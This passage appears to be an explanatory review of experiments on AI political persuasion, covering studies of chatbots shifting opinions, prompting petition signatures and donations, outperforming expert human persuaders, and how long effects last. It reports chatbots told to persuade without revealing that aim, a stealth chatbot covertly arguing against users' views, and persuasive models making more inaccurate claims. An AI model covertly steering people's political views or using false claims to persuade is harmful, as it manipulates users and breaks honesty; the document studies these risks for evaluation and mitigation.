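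The researchers then picked the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, instructions, post-training and personalisation. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 in the average condition. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about one to about seven per conversation, but accurate claims also rose, from about five to about sixteen, so it is unclear from these figures which kind changed people's minds.

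Two further checks suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across the study's conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. AISI suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts. To settle the question, a researcher would have to keep the number of claims fixed and randomly vary how many were false, which would mean deliberately misinforming some participants.

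### Would people have these conversations?

One objection is that the researchers paid participants to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that participants earned their full fee after two turns but averaged seven. This shows that people will continue a political conversation with a chatbot, but not that they would start one. The researchers describe this as perhaps the most important limit on real-world persuasion.

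Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the objection directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 US voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

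Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes. The estimate for stealth persuasion was 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The large effect of the open conversation supports Hackenburg's findings. The stealth version had little effect partly because it said little about basic income. Four in ten people in that group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic topics. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People still noticed something and were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. A determined company might have a larger effect, since Velez and colleagues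 kept the arguments restrained and did not train the models to persuade.

Ordinary political use of chatbots is also quite different from a debate. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. The effects in the *Science* paper are therefore best read as evidence of what a chatbot can do once someone is already discussing an issue with it, not as a forecast of how far public opinion will move.

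### The dispute over tailoring

A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues contrast this result with Hackenburg's small effect and suggest that the studies may define personalisation differently. Hackenburg's models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions details such as age, education and party, but no personality profile.

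The researchers also disagree about what counts as a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) among work that emphasises the power and danger of personalisation, while Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effects are modest.

Whether microtargeting helps may also depend on the issue. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which untargeted messages were enough to move opinion on basic income, but only microtargeted ones clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

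Hackenburg estimates that personalisation adds 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The 2024 experiment was too small to detect such a gain reliably, so its null result does not conflict with this one. Conversation may also narrow the gap between chatbots with and without a profile of the user, because people reveal their views as they talk and either kind of chatbot can respond to them. The evidence suggests a small average benefit from the kinds of tailoring Hackenburg tested, but does not show whether personality profiles would add more.

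### Chatbots and political knowledge

If persuasive chatbots make more false claims, people who use chatbots to read about politics might end up misinformed. Kirk and Hackenburg both worked on an AISI study of this, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their choice.

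They then ran randomised controlled trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20. Taylor and Richey found similar results in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which compared ChatGPT with Google on crime rates and vaccine safety.

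"As effectively" slightly overstates the result. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on the scale of their statistical model as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either tool could still have a modest advantage, though a large one is unlikely.

This result is compatible with the *Science* paper because the two studies measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues mainly measured whether people could tell true statements from false ones, and compared chatbots with another source of information. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people agreed with a political position, and compared a persuasive conversation with none. Someone can become better informed and be persuaded at the same time. For example, a chatbot arguing for a car-free high street might accurately describe three towns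 where trade improved but leave out two where it fell. The user would learn true facts and might well change their mind.

Instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive made no detectable difference in the knowledge study, which is more surprising. One likely reason is that the chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts towards a claim and shifts away from it could cancel out in the average. Participants also had a research task to complete, so they may have spent more of the conversation asking for facts than listening to an argument. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a strong built-in political bias, which the study did not include, might change beliefs more.

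## Whether AI persuasion changes actions, beats experts and lasts

The *Science* experiments mostly measured opinions, minutes after a conversation, and did not compare the chatbots with human persuaders. A campaign also needs people to act, and it can already hire human persuaders. Hackenburg has since tested whether chatbots can get people to act, whether they do better than skilled humans, and how much of the effect remains months later.

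### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and pig farming. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth, the control group, talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling.

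Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

The second experiment used several newer models, two new petitions and a new set of persuasion strategies. The new strategies alone do not explain the increase, because one instruction used in both experiments raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

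Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation donated 8p more of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the petition's organisation keep other money they had raised when they could switch it to another charity. In a dull task where each click raised 3p, they made 2.3 more clicks, but this result depended on one petition, about child poverty.

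### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilising supporters

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

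Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but there are too few conditions to rule out a real link. A standard calculation puts the first correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the second between about −0.6 and 0.8.

The results for information are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The equivalent correlations for signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the weakest for getting signatures, at 16.2 points.

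Letting the model choose freely among all the other strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Helping the person plan when and how to act came next, at 21.2 points, followed by leading them from small agreements to an explicit pledge, at 20.6. Every strategy increased signing, and the gap between the best and worst was only 7.5 points, so the choice of strategy seems to matter less for signing than for opinions.

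Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this using political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. Persuasion changes an unconvinced person's mind, and mobilisation prompts action from someone who already agrees. Suppose a voter has always thought that seats in parliament should match votes but has never done anything about it. More facts about electoral systems will hardly change that opinion, but a prompt to sign a petition now may be enough to get the voter to act. An opponent of reform might soften considerably after hearing the same facts and still not sign.

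The data fit this account. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were mainly among those who did. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had no room left to move up the opinion scale.

The *Science* paper measured effects on opinion, so the factors it identified may rank differently in their effects on action. A study that measures only opinions could also miss most of a chatbot's effect on people who already agree with it. The new results do not show that a chatbot could get someone to vaccinate a child or join a strike, since the researchers paid participants to have the conversations and signing a petition takes very little effort.

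### The contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is the latest version of the June 2026 preprint that Kirk co-wrote.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy positions. A web platform then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI discussing something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the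 *Science* experiments.

The table shows each group's persuasive effect and how far AI was ahead of it.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
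| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners came from a four-round contest among 1,154 ordinary participants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

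The researchers gave these three groups strong financial incentives to be persuasive. The top four persuaders in each group won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would receive £7.50. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue best.

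Skill made a difference, since the tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than the laypeople, but AI was ahead on all ten issues. Of the participants who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The best human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. The individual estimates are rough because each persuader had few conversations, from about eight on average for laypeople to 25 for returning debaters. The statistical model also pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI.

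The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

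After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them. Before coaching, its lead over the same group was 6.0 points, using only the AI's results from that experiment. The table shows 4.6 points because it averages the AI's results over three experiments.

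Some features of the contest favoured AI. The platform disabled copying and pasting to stop people using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner in an ordinary chat could paste in prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better. Humans may also be more persuasive when speaking or meeting face to face, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text.

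### Holding AI to human speed

The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to send one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in the second experiment to an AI that wrote at about the debaters' length and speed, to test whether the difference in length and speed explained the AI's lead.

Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day:

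new target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose they want an average of 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51. In practice, the final average was 55.

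The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI.

This is stronger evidence than the *Science* paper had, because the researchers randomised how much the AI could write and how fast. But they changed length and speed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Participants' ratings suggest that information was important. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of argument strength and how much people learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

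Information density does not explain everything, though. Judging by the coaching figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but did no better. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, the step from five claims to 12 is nearly as large as the step from 12 to 37, which gained the AI 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by 3 or 4 points. Either people persuade more with each claim, or AI loses something besides information when it has to be brief.

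Accuracy seemed to matter less than quantity, since the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also had little sense of when a persuader was wrong. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Outsiders can rerun the statistics and read 24 published examples, but they cannot check most of the conversations because AISI does not release transcripts that contain personal data or could help someone train a persuasive model.

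In the interview with Falling Walls, Hackenburg describes slowing models down as "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". It would probably help most on messaging platforms, which could limit how fast automated accounts reply. Slowing down all chatbots would make them much worse at ordinary tasks, and nobody could enforce the limit on an open model running on someone's own computer. A restricted model would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and could talk to thousands of people at once.

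### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's lead extended from opinions to actions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser, an AI or the neutral control chatbot, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

The petition experiments had shown that facts about an issue were a weak way to get people to act. The researchers therefore instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to use concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, which they call impact-efficacy information. For example, a persuader might explain what £1 buys for a child, rather than how many children live in poverty.

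Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, 14.7 fewer, so AI was about three times as effective. Most of the advantage came from larger gifts, since AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 points more than the canvassers did.

Why AI did better here is less clear. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including several its instructions had not mentioned, but they may have given high marks to whichever partner had convinced them. This experiment also had no AI restricted to human speed, so the finding that this restriction removes AI's lead has been tested on opinions but not on donations.

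The stakes were also very low. Someone who gives away most of an unexpected £1 might not set up a monthly payment from their own bank account.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the contest with experts contacted all their participants again.

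Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinion answered a follow-up. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced AI's lead to 1.5 points. AI's effect was still distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' effect no longer was.

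About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore remained. The decline seems to slow, because if the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none would have been left after ten months. But the two follow-ups involved different models and issues, so the comparison is loose.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even a small lasting effect is evidence that participants weren't only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although the researchers had thought AI's effect might fade faster because its long, quick messages left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. They had not preregistered the follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results.

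The study did not detect a lasting effect on donations. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked with AI or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group. This may not matter much for fundraising or petitions, since the charity keeps the first donation and the signature stays on the petition. A campaign trying to change votes would have to reach people shortly before an election or keep talking to them. It is not known whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

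### The problem of reaching people

All of these experiments begin with someone who has agreed to talk. Ben Tappin, a co-author of the *Science* paper and both 2026 preprints, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that this leaves out the more important part of mass persuasion, which is getting people to see the message at all.

The total effect of a message depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If a conversation moves 10,000 people by 12 points and an advert moves a million people by half a point, the advert has more than four times the total effect.

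Reaching people also costs money, and AI does not reduce that cost. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is only about 25% to 50%, even though the conversation itself is almost free, because the estimate includes the cost of getting the voter's attention.

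The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that 1.7% of voters replied when one campaign used chatbots to text them. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if each person who replied moved by 13 points, the average across all 100,000 would move by only about 0.2 points.

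Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because adverts differ from conversations and many other things affect election results. It makes a very large effect unlikely but could not reveal a small one. Low reply rates would also limit human volunteers sending texts, so AI could still be the better choice for a campaign that has decided to send them.

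Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. The contest with experts tested none of these. For example, it gave every persuader an audience, so it did not measure the skill a politician needs to draw a crowd.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They write that lack of exposure may be the main obstacle to getting people to act, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study. The companies that run popular chatbots are a partial exception because they already have people's attention. Hackenburg says 900 million people talk with a chatbot every week. But most of them aren't doing so to discuss politics, and Velez and colleagues found in an eight-week trial that slipping arguments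 into everyday conversations had little effect.

### What Hackenburg expects for politics

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and governments might get better systems than their opponents and use them in place of professional persuaders. Even if everyone had the same systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, a chatbot that argues for only one side of a referendum could tilt the result.

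The researchers also describe the opposite possibility, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals. Voters might also become better informed if chatbots are more accurate than the leaflets and speeches they replace. In the contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Because participants rarely noticed errors, the researchers place responsibility for accuracy mainly on those who build and deploy the models.

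In the Falling Walls interview, Hackenburg proposed that influence on humans should become "a standard axis of AI evaluation", which governments and developers would test before and after a model's release. Hackenburg has presented the research to the UK intelligence community and reviewed the second International AI Safety Report, which cites the research.

Hackenburg also says in the interview that AI persuasion works through "informational density rather than psychological manipulation". The experiments largely support the point about informational density for opinions, but not for actions. Facts about the issue were the weakest way to get signatures, and prompting people to make a pledge or imagine their future regret worked at least as well. Evaluators who tested only for an unusual number of claims could therefore miss a model that is good at getting people to act.
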